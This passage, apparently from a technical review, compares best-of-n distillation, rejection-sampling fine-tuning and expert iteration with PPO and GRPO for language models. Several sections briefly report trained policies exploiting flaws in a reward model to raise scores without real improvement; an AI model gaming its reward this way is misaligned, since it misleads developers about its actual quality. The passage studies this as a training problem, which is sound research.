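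A student with limited capacity also learns a different distribution when it minimizes backward KL. In the email example, the student with the lowest backward KL writes 95% of its emails in one register, mixes registers in about 5%, and almost never writes the other good kind. It gains consistency but loses variety, and in training this tendency can make a policy collapse onto a narrow set of answers.

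Amini and colleagues minimized the backward KL with PPO and called the method variational best-of-n. They estimated F for each prompt in advance by scoring samples from the reference model, and found that the estimates hardly changed beyond 200 samples. Once F is estimated, raising n from 8 to 512 weakens the KL penalty but requires no more samples from the reference model.

On the movie reviews, they pooled the runs of four training methods and looked for those on the Pareto front, meaning runs that no other run beat on both KL and performance. Variational best-of-n supplied half of them, however they measured performance:

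| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the classifier's score | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Variational best-of-n's advantage over PPO on average reward is surprising, because no method could beat a perfectly trained PPO policy on this measure at the same KL. The advantage must come from training that got closer to its target, perhaps because a rank-based reward is easier to optimize.

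The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Amini and colleagues trained with one reward model and evaluated with a larger one, which makes it harder for a student to score well by exploiting quirks of the training reward. Variational best-of-n clearly beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly equaled it at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 still beat every trained model, so the distillation was incomplete even with reinforcement learning.

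### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, combined the two divergences. Their loss is the Jeffreys divergence,

$$(1-w)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \| \pi_\theta) + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_n),$$

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 it reduces to SFT on best-of-n answers, and at w = 1 to the same objective as variational best-of-n. Varying w therefore shows what a policy gradient adds when the target stays the same.

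They tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on news summarization, with a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary, for n = 4, 8 and 16. The even mixture reduced both divergences. It also raised the average log F of the student's answers about as much as pure backward KL did, and more than pure SFT did. This is close to a direct test of the missing parts, since the starting model, reward model and target were the same for all three weights. The result favors keeping the policy gradient. But it comes from one task, and log F is also the quantity that the backward KL optimizes, so the measure favored the two settings that included that term.

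The SFT half of this loss needs n samples for each training answer, so a large n takes a lot of compute. BOND avoids the need for a large n by using a moving anchor, a second copy of the model that supplies the samples and follows the student as it improves. Taking the best of n samples from a best-of-n policy is the same as taking the best of n² from the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, would therefore be equivalent to best-of-1024. In the summarization experiment, training with a fixed n leveled off, and did so earlier when n was small, while training with a moving anchor kept improving. Both followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL, so the moving anchor took the student further along the curve but did not increase the reward at a given KL.

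The practical version, J-BOND, always uses n = 2. For each prompt it draws two answers from the anchor and one from the student, and then makes three adjustments:

- It runs an SFT step on the better of the anchor's two answers.
- It runs a policy-gradient step on the student's answer, with a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if that answer scores below both of the anchor's and 0 otherwise.
- It moves the anchor's parameters a small part of the way toward the student's, for example 2%.

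The penalty of −2.77 is set so that the expected reward of a median answer equals log F at the median. Such an answer loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −2.77/4, or −0.69. The policy-gradient term in J-BOND only penalizes bad answers, and the algorithm rewards good ones through SFT.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Google's open model Gemma 7B. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE with any of four penalty strengths. When they varied w in J-BOND, the even mixture gave a better trade-off than pure SFT or pure backward KL, so the imitation term was contributing too.

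They then took the best checkpoints of each method to other tests:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Judged against Mistral 7B v1 (scale −1.5 to 1.5) | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Judged against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Judged against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
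| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gaps in the comparisons judged by Google's Gemini are small. The largest gap is 9 points, on GSM8K, but the training used conversational prompts, so this gap may reflect how much mathematical ability each method preserved as well as how much it taught. Calculating the share of the gain recovered would require scores for the starting model, which these figures don't include.

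### BoNBoN and WIND

BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of win rates, uses the worst of the n samples as well as the best. One part of its loss is SFT on the best answer, y_b. The other part contrasts y_b with the worst answer, y_w:

$$L = -\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_b|x) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - m_n\right)^2.$$

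The number m_n is the average gap between the two log-ratios under the exact best-of-n policy. For continuous scores, that policy's log-ratio is log n + (n−1) log F. The average of log F is −1/n for the best of n samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so

$$m_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

which is 1 for n = 2 and 5.5 for n = 4. While the student's gap is smaller than m_n, the contrast raises the best answer relative to the worst. Once the gap is too large, the contrast pulls it back. DPO has no such stopping point.

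Gui and colleagues reported that BoNBoN achieved high win rates with little effect on aspects of the answers that the reward did not target. Amini and colleagues found it much less effective in their comparison. Few of the best runs on movie reviews used BoNBoN, and on summarization it was competitive only at low sampling temperatures. Amini and colleagues followed Gui and colleagues' recommendation to set α so that both parts of the loss contributed equally. However, BoNBoN learned from a fixed pair of answers per prompt, whereas variational best-of-n kept sampling from the model being trained, so the comparison doesn't show that the loss caused the difference in results.

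In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved that repeated best-of-n distillation converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the average log of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as its opponent's, with or without a KL penalty. Their method, WIND, replaces the log probability with the probability itself, which is easier to estimate. The two games have the same solution without the penalty and very close solutions when the penalty is small.

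Without the penalty, each exact WIND update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\, e^{\eta W_t(y)},$$

where W_t(y) is the chance that y beats a fresh answer from the current policy and η is the step size. A penalty adds a pull toward the reference model. In practice WIND draws two answers per prompt from the current model and has a judge model compare them. It then fits the student to a target that is higher for an answer that won and lower for one that lost. A single opponent is enough, because a squared-error fit to noisy wins and losses converges on the average win rate.

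Yang, Mei and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts in each. WIND scored 77.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.1% for a variant of J-BOND and 74.9% for SPPO, an earlier method based on a similar game. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, WIND scored 8.20, the J-BOND variant 7.78 and SPPO 7.91. SPPO did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.9% against WIND's 79.3%. WIND also took less time to generate data. The experiments didn't compare WIND with plain RFT or PPO, so the results rank methods with a similar goal but don't show how much of any method's performance comes from its differences from RFT.

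### What counts as removing reinforcement learning

All these methods answer to the name of best-of-n distillation or descend from it, but as ablations they are very different.

| Method | Answers used in training | Policy gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | best of n from the reference model | no | no |
| Variational best-of-n | student's current answers | yes | yes |
| J-BOND | better of two from the anchor, plus one from the student | yes | yes |
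| BoNBoN | best and worst of n from the reference model | no | yes |
| WIND | pairs from the current model | no | yes |

J-BOND outperformed REINFORCE, but this does not prove that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because J-BOND itself contains a REINFORCE-style update with a reward designed to lower the probability of bad answers. BoNBoN and WIND have no policy-gradient step, but they also lower the probability of losing answers. Only plain RFT removes both the policy-gradient update and the negative gradient. If any of the other three methods matches PPO, the negative gradient may be part of the reason.

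The same methods are more useful as intermediate steps in a comparison. Comparing best-of-n sampling with RFT measures how much performance is lost through imitation. Comparing RFT with variational best-of-n at the same n measures the combined effect of the policy gradient and its fresh samples, since both methods have the same target. Comparing variational best-of-n with ordinary PPO measures the effect of replacing raw scores with ranks. A direct comparison of RFT with PPO combines all these differences, so a gap between them may come as much from poor imitation or the shape of the reward as from RFT's lack of a negative gradient.

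### In model recipes

A training recipe can include both RFT and reinforcement learning, so developers rarely have to choose between them. Lambert writes that RFT can follow SFT, reinforcement learning from a reward model, or reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. He describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. OpenAI's early web-browsing model WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat both used it.

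In an earlier version of their BOND paper, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) reported that J-BOND was used to fine-tune several of Google's open models, including Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. It replaced a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, though J-BOND itself uses a policy gradient.

The more recent *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents, describes a recipe that puts RFT after two stages of GRPO. The first GRPO stage elicits reasoning, and the second uses more specialized rewards. The RFT stage then generates reasoning data by rejection sampling and trains the model on it. Because the model that generates this data has already been through GRPO, the student inherits the effects of GRPO's negative gradients through the samples. A high score for the finished model is therefore no evidence that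 RFT could have achieved the same result without reinforcement learning.

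## Expert iteration

RFT's samples all come from the reference model, so answers that only the improved student could produce never enter the data. Expert iteration removes that limit by sampling from the latest model in each round. Comparing it with full reinforcement learning shows how much of the gain comes from something other than fresh samples.

### Tree search as the expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A slow "expert", Monte Carlo tree search, ran 10,000 simulations for each position to find a strong move. A fast "apprentice", a neural network, learned to predict the expert's choices. The apprentice then guided the search toward promising moves, which made the next expert stronger. Search guided by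 a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned faster than REINFORCE and reached stronger play. Frequent small rounds of 24,300 new moves each worked substantially better than three rounds of 243,000, although the small rounds also reused moves from earlier rounds. DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for its Go program AlphaGo Zero and used about 100,000 times as much computation to train it.

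In most language-model versions, the expert is much weaker than tree search because it only samples several answers and filters them. Tree search looks ahead, so it can find strong moves that the network alone would rarely choose. The Hex result therefore doesn't show that a policy gradient is unnecessary, because the search gave the apprentice information that was not available to REINFORCE.

Some recent work returns to search. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing networks, converted their searches into written reasoning, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the text. The model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. However, the language model never guides the search, so this is distillation from an outside expert without expert iteration's feedback loop.

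### Versions for language models

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. They showed the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it attempt each training problem once, always choosing the most likely next token. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the new model for the next round of attempts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

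The loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because unsolved problems supply no data. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and training on that reasoning with the hint removed. This makes STaR a poor ablation of RLHF, because the hinted answers were not sampled from the policy given the original prompt alone.

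In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left out the hint after it produced many more solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning in early tests. For each problem, their method, ReST-EM, draws 32 samples in mathematics or 64 in coding and keeps at most 10 correct ones. Like STaR, it fine-tunes the original model in every round.

ReST-EM simplifies ReST, a method that Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues developed for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). In ReST's outer loop, a Grow step samples many translations of each sentence and scores them with a reward model. In the inner loop, several Improve steps reuse that one set, so the model doesn't have to generate new samples for each training run. Each Improve step trains only on translations that score above a threshold, which rises from step to step, for example from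 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step also continues from the previous policy at a lower learning rate, because the data shrink as the threshold rises. With a right-or-wrong reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same answers, so ReST-EM needs only one Improve step per round.

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, describes a loop with much shorter rounds. Each round samples K answers to every prompt in a small batch and trains the model on the best answer to each prompt. The next round samples from the updated model.

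| Method | Each round starts from | Answers kept per prompt | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | original model | one, if correct, or a hinted one | every round |
| ReST | previous policy | all above a rising threshold, plus the original human data | every Grow step, shared by several Improve steps |
| ReST-EM | original model | up to 10 correct, from 32 or 64 | every round |
| RAFT | previous policy | best of K | every small batch |

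The model that each round of training starts from affects performance on other tasks. Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. The two did about equally well on APPS, the coding benchmark used for training, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark that wasn't. Restarting keeps drift from building up over the rounds, which is part of what the KL penalty does in full reinforcement learning.

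### Expert iteration as expectation-maximization

The EM in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Let r(x, y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the model's chance of solving problem x is P_θ(x) = Σ r(x, y) π_θ(y|x). For any distribution q over answers, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y|x)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log r(x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

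EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

The E-step holds the model fixed and chooses the best q, which is r(x, y) π_θ(y|x)/P_θ(x) and makes the two sides of the inequality equal. This q is the model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones gives samples from this distribution.

The M-step holds q fixed and updates the model. Only the KL term depends on the model, and minimizing it means maximizing the average log-probability of the kept answers, which is SFT. If both steps are exact, the average of log P_θ over the training problems cannot decrease.

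Unlike expected reward, this objective increases as much when one problem's success rate rises from 1% to 2% as when another's rises from 50% to 100%. This holds only if every problem has equal weight in the M-step, and keeping all correct samples gives easier problems more weight. With 32 samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 29 training answers, and one that it solves 10% of the time supplies about 3. The cap of 10 reduces this imbalance from about 9:1 to about 3:1.

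If the steps were exact, a second round would change nothing, because after the first the model would already solve every training problem it had any chance of solving. Repeating ReST-EM can help only because, in practice, sampling misses some solutions and training copies the rest imperfectly. The model may then use what it learned from the problems it solved to solve others in the next round.

### Several rounds of best-of-n

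Taking the best of n by a graded score is different, because even perfect rounds keep improving the policy, which is what BOND's moving anchor exploits. Suppose each round distills the best-of-n policy exactly. A best-of-n answer scores below y only if all n samples do, so the fraction F of answers scoring below y becomes Fⁿ under the new policy. Applying best-of-n again means putting Fⁿ in place of F and π_n in place of π_ref:

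$$n\,\big(F^{n}\big)^{n-1}\,\pi_n = n\,F^{n^2-n}\cdot n\,F^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = n^2 F^{n^2-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_{n^2}.$$

Each further round raises the fraction to the nth power again, so k perfect rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to best-of-n^k. For example, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16, just as the best of the winners from four groups of four is the best of all 16 entrants in a tournament.

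The table shows three perfect rounds of best-of-4. The last column gives the average score in standard deviations above the reference model's mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | Samples drawn per prompt | KL from the reference (nats) | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 8 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
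| 3 | best-of-64 | 12 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |

Three rounds of best-of-4 match best-of-64 with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64, because by the third round a single sample from the model is as good as the best of 16 from the original. Six rounds of best-of-2 also match best-of-64 with 12 samples, but they need twice as many training runs.

Even in this ideal case, the gain shrinks each round, from 1.03 standard deviations in the first to 0.74 in the second and 0.58 in the third. A shrinking gain therefore doesn't by itself mean that something has gone wrong.

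Imitation errors are one of several reasons real training falls short of the ideal, and they compound over rounds. If a student trained on the best of four samples improves only as much as exact best-of-3 would, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-27. If it improves only as much as best-of-2, they are equivalent to best-of-8.

Small samples also miss rare answers. Suppose the reference model produces the best answer to a prompt with probability one in a thousand. Sixty-four samples include that answer 6% of the time, but the four samples of the first round include it only 0.4% of the time. When the best answer is absent, the student trains on another answer and may become even less likely to produce the best one.

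Each round of selection also favors outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. If distillation is perfect, three rounds of best-of-4 exploit a flaw in the reward model as strongly as one round of best-of-64. Gulcehre and colleagues found that a second Grow step raised the reward but not the human ratings. A program that checks only the final answer has a similar weakness, because it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

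The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a developer wants improvement on new prompts. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, most of the gain came in the first round and test accuracy fell in the second.

### Fresh samples against more samples

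A second round adds both new samples and more training, so a fair test of whether samples from the updated model help has to give the one-round method the same total number of samples. Singh and colleagues ran this comparison on MATH with Google's PaLM 2-L. The model scored 40.3% after one round with three times the usual number of samples. With the usual number per round, it scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

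Refreshing thus improved the score by 1.6 points at an equal sampling budget, a small difference for single training runs. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. They attributed this to variance between runs, which they lacked the resources to measure.

They also tested whether the model's own solutions were better training material than human ones by training one model on a single human-written solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions and another on a single model-written solution to each. The model-written solutions worked better, so the advantage of self-generated data doesn't come only from having more of it.

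Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) also found, in *OptProver*, that training on a model's own output worked better than training on proofs from other sources. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems about mathematical optimization in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Fine-tuning it directly on formalized textbook proofs made it worse. They then ran expert iteration, using a search over proof steps as the expert. Two rounds raised the share of benchmark theorems proved from 13.25% to 28.75% with one attempt, and from 32% to 50% with 32 attempts. The first round brought the largest gain, and later rounds added progressively less.

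After expert iteration, Li and colleagues trained the model further on pairs of proof steps, using a variant of DPO that favors a step leading to a proof over one that failed or led nowhere. This raised the two figures to 37.75% and 55.25%. The added stage includes a negative gradient, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the model also received more training.

Early comparisons with full reinforcement learning disagreed. In DeepSeekMath's experiment, GRPO outperformed refreshed RFT with the help of a trained reward model. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on grade-school mathematics in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. The two methods performed similarly, with expert iteration ahead in most settings, and needed similar numbers of samples. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored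 far beyond the solutions the SFT model could already produce. The details of a method's update may matter less when it finds few new solutions.

### A controlled comparison with GRPO

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its update or from the data it effectively selects. GRPO learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers, which favors prompts of intermediate difficulty. If this filter explains the advantage, RFT should do as well on the same prompts.

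Each problem in the study gives a range of whole numbers, some steps such as keeping the even ones or squaring each, and a final operation such as taking the median. The answer is one integer, which a program can check. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

Chaudhry sampled the base model eight times on each problem and labeled the problem easy if at least six answers were right, hard if at most one was, and medium otherwise. One training set had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set on which the base model had given both right and wrong answers.

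RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model and trained on all the distinct correct ones. A three-round version, run only on the curated prompts, drew 64 answers per prompt in each round from the current model. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight fresh answers to each of eight prompts. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs but did not tune GRPO, using a published recipe almost unchanged, so poor tuning of RFT cannot explain a lead for GRPO. The GRPO recipe had no KL penalty, and its clipping had no effect because it made only one update per batch, so neither can have caused GRPO's advantage here.

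The base model scored 67.3% on 300 test problems. The trained models' scores are averages over three seeds:

| Training prompts | One-round RFT | Three-round RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead over one-round RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | not run | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | not run | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

On the curated prompts, one round of RFT recovered none of GRPO's gain over the base model, and three rounds recovered 27%. Chaudhry instead divides the 3.2 points that refreshing added by the 10.9-point gap between one-round RFT and GRPO, which gives about 30%.

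These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. When Chaudhry sampled answers at temperature 1, the base model got 42.5% right, one-round RFT on curated prompts 51.2%, three-round RFT 58.5% and GRPO 76.3%. One round of RFT thus recovered 26% of GRPO's gain over the base model and three rounds recovered 47%, both larger shares than with greedy decoding. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. RFT's improvement on sampled answers may therefore come mostly from format. With greedy decoding, the same control scored 63.7%, below the base model, so format cannot explain GRPO's gain there.

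**Prompt curation.** RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on only the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Chaudhry had registered the opposite prediction, that curation would close most of RFT's gap with GRPO. Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO, which already ignores uninformative groups. On the mixed prompts, the share of these groups rose from under 30% at the start of training to over 60% at the end.

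Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the test problems. The base model solved 29% of these, and the one-round RFT models solved between 23% and 30%. The GRPO models solved 41% when trained on easy prompts, 53% when trained on curated prompts and 58% when trained on mixed prompts. On easy problems, all the methods scored between 92% and 97%.

RFT's training data help explain this, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers it kept from the mixed prompts came from hard ones. Chaudhry did not limit the number of answers kept per prompt, whereas Singh and colleagues kept at most 10. A cap might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test one.

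GRPO made the model solve problems more reliably but did not enlarge the set of problems it could solve at all. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%.

On the easy and mixed prompts, GRPO and RFT each drew 19,200 answers. On the curated prompts, GRPO drew 19,200 but RFT drew only 14,016, or 192 for each of 73 prompts. GRPO led by a similar margin on all three sets, so its extra samples are unlikely to explain its lead on the curated prompts. Chaudhry deliberately left the amount of training unequal. On the curated prompts, one-round RFT took 1,664 optimizer steps on correct answers alone, while GRPO took 300 on both correct and incorrect answers.

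The one-round and three-round versions of RFT drew the same number of answers, so comparing them is a second test of fresh samples. The three-round version scored 3.2 points higher, compared with a gain of 1.6 points from refreshing in the MATH experiment. It also kept more correct answers (7,828 versus 6,653) and took about 300 more steps.

Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its test score by up to 2.3 points, so the 3.2-point gain from refreshing and the 2.7-point loss from curation are both uncertain. GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 points is much too large to be explained by this variation. Chaudhry registered the comparison between GRPO and RFT on the curated prompts before training, but added the three-round version and the other two comparisons after seeing test results.

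Answer length also complicates the comparison, because the study scored any answer that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong, and GRPO's models wrote longer answers. Even if every cut-off RFT answer counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so those results don't support a conclusion.

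Three-round RFT still trailed GRPO by 7.7 points. This gap reflects the combined effect of GRPO's negative gradient, its comparison of answers within a group, its 300 sample refreshes instead of 3, its higher learning rate and its larger number of samples. Chaudhry notes that Xiong and colleagues, who drew new samples at every iteration, found filtered fine-tuning competitive with GRPO. The study used one synthetic task, one small model and at most 100 training prompts, so its finding that a few rounds of this RFT recipe fell short of GRPO may not hold for expert iteration in general.

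### A policy that policy gradients made worse

In *HexIt*, Narayanan and Persson (2026) found that expert iteration helped on a problem where policy gradients hurt performance. The task is to divide a solid object into well-shaped six-sided blocks, which engineers use in physical simulations. The policy is a small network, not a language model, and it inserts corners, edges and faces one at a time. Solved test objects took a median of 153 decisions, and success can be determined only at the end. A random policy never succeeded in thousands of attempts.

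Narayanan and Persson first trained the network to imitate divisions known to be correct, a form of SFT. They then ran up to five rounds of expert iteration on 12,000 training objects. In each round, they attempted mainly the objects still unsolved, stored the best successful divisions, and trained the latest policy on these and the original examples. On large objects with beveled edges, where the first policy was weakest, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rose from 0.203 to 0.355. On smaller ones, it rose from 0.915 to 0.944.

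A control run tested whether the gain came from the new solutions or only from extra training. It continued from the first round's policy with the same number of updates but no new solutions. Its validation score rose from 0.533 to 0.540, while the main run reached 0.574. This suggests that the gain came from the new solutions, but the control used a single seed, and the 95% interval for the difference between the final scores just includes zero.

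Narayanan and Persson ran three policy gradient methods from the same imitation-trained network: PPO, GRPO and VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates advantages by playing out extra continuations. All three made the policy worse. On validation objects, the chance of success within 20 attempts fell by 0.074 with PPO and 0.081 with GRPO when a limit on KL divergence stopped the updates early, and by 0.146 with VinePPO.

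The test was too small to rank the methods. It used only 64 training objects and included no expert-iteration run of the same size. The settings came from an earlier pilot and may have suited the task badly, since the KL divergence was well over the limit at step 20 of 1,000, the first step where the limit could stop training. A method that trained only on successes improved the policy on those 64 objects but lowered its chance of success within 20 attempts on the validation objects. Dropping the negative gradient was therefore not enough to make training on so few objects generalize. Expert iteration may have succeeded partly because it used a much larger pool of 12,000 objects.

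## How close the methods come with a reward model trained on human preferences

A reward model trained on human preferences makes mistakes, so a higher score does not always mean a better answer. Comparisons therefore need to measure both how much each method raised the score and how often people, or a model standing in for them, preferred its answers. These measurements can rank the methods differently.

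### One round of RFT against PPO

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct early test in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled pairs of answers from this SFT model for another 10,000 instructions, and had annotators choose the better answer in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to score answers to 20,000 further instructions. Their "expert iteration" was a single round of training on best-of-n answers, so it is plain RFT.

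Dubois and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. Crowdworkers supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments in one version, and 13 simulated annotators supplied them in the other. The simulated annotators were OpenAI models with various prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of their training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The judges compared each method's answers to 805 test instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

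| Method | Human win rate | Share of PPO's gain | Simulated win rate | Share of PPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.3% | 0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| RFT, one round | 45.7% | 13% ± 21 | 41.9% | 51% ± 21 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 50.7% | 59% ± 20 | 45.0% | 82% ± 23 |
| PPO | 55.1% | 100% | 46.8% | 100% |

With human judges, for example, RFT gained 1.4 points and PPO gained 10.8, so RFT's share is 13%. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, calculated from the errors of about 1.7 points that Dubois and colleagues report for each win rate. A 95% interval for RFT's share runs from −28% to 54% with human judges and from 11% to 92% with simulated ones, so the two results don't contradict each other. The calculation treats the win rates as independent, although all the models answered the same instructions, and it leaves out variation from retraining the models.

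The raw differences support firmer conclusions. With human judges, PPO beat RFT by 9.4 points, nearly four standard errors. RFT's lead over SFT was smaller than one standard error, so RFT may not have improved on SFT. In the simulation, PPO beat RFT by 4.9 points, or two standard errors. PPO's lead over best-of-n sampling was less than two standard errors with either kind of judge.

About half of the human-judged gap between RFT and PPO arose because the RFT model did not match the best-of-n sampling it was trained to copy. Best-of-n sampling scored 5.0 points higher than RFT, and PPO scored 4.4 points higher than best-of-n sampling. This split is approximate because best-of-n sampling used a temperature of 1.0 and the trained models used 0.7. The value of n is also uncertain. Dubois and colleagues label the method best-of-1024 in their main results but elsewhere report a human win rate of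 51% for best-of-16.

RFT did worse than PPO despite using many more samples. It worked best with 16 answers to each of the 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 in all. PPO drew 512 answers per step and performed best after 40 to 80 steps, or 20,000 to 41,000 answers. PPO also took under two hours on one eight-GPU machine, while RFT needed about four hours for sampling and up to another hour for training.

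### Answer length

The methods rank in the same order by human win rate and by answer length. Answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 458 for RFT, 565 for best-of-16 sampling, and 683 for PPO after 40 steps. Human annotators chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, so some of PPO's lead may come from its longer answers.

But length alone does not explain the results. Another SFT model, trained on all 52,000 available demonstrations, wrote answers 38% longer than those of the SFT model in the table, yet its human win rate was lower, at 40.7%. RFT achieved 45% of PPO's increase in length but only 13% of its increase in win rate.

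Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers and could not tell whether training had made the models more accurate. A win rate measures what judges prefer, and PPO may be better than RFT at producing those qualities, including length.

### Two comparisons that PPO lost

*RAFT* reports the opposite ranking. The experiment compared RAFT, which repeats best-of-K fine-tuning in short rounds, with PPO, starting both from the same LLaMA-7B SFT model. The prompts came from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

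| Method | Average reward | Share of the best PPO run's gain |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.77 | 0% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 94% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 100% |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 99% |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 110% |

Human raters compared answers to 100 test prompts. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to the PPO model with the stronger penalty by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred it to the PPO model with the weaker penalty, but by 44 to 32, a margin that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 preferred RAFT by at least two to one in both comparisons.

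PPO trained only a LoRA adapter, because it has to keep several models in memory at once, while RAFT updated all of the model's weights. RAFT's advantage may therefore come partly from training more of the weights. That advantage matters to a developer with limited memory, but the difference in what was trained weakens the comparison as an ablation. RAFT's answers were also 22% longer than those of the PPO model with the stronger penalty.

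Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO on German-to-English translation, using a reward scale from 0 to 100. Supervised training alone scored 70.9 and PPO scored 71.6. ReST scored 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. ReST's gain after one Grow step was nearly 1,000% of PPO's, but only because PPO gained 0.7 points.

PPO also cut the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that PPO was exploiting the reward model. Exploitation should raise the reward substantially, but here the reward hardly moved, so a poorly tuned PPO run is at least as plausible an explanation. PPO drew 24 million distinct samples and ReST drew 16 million in its first Grow step, so sample counts don't explain the result. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, but they did not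 rate PPO's.

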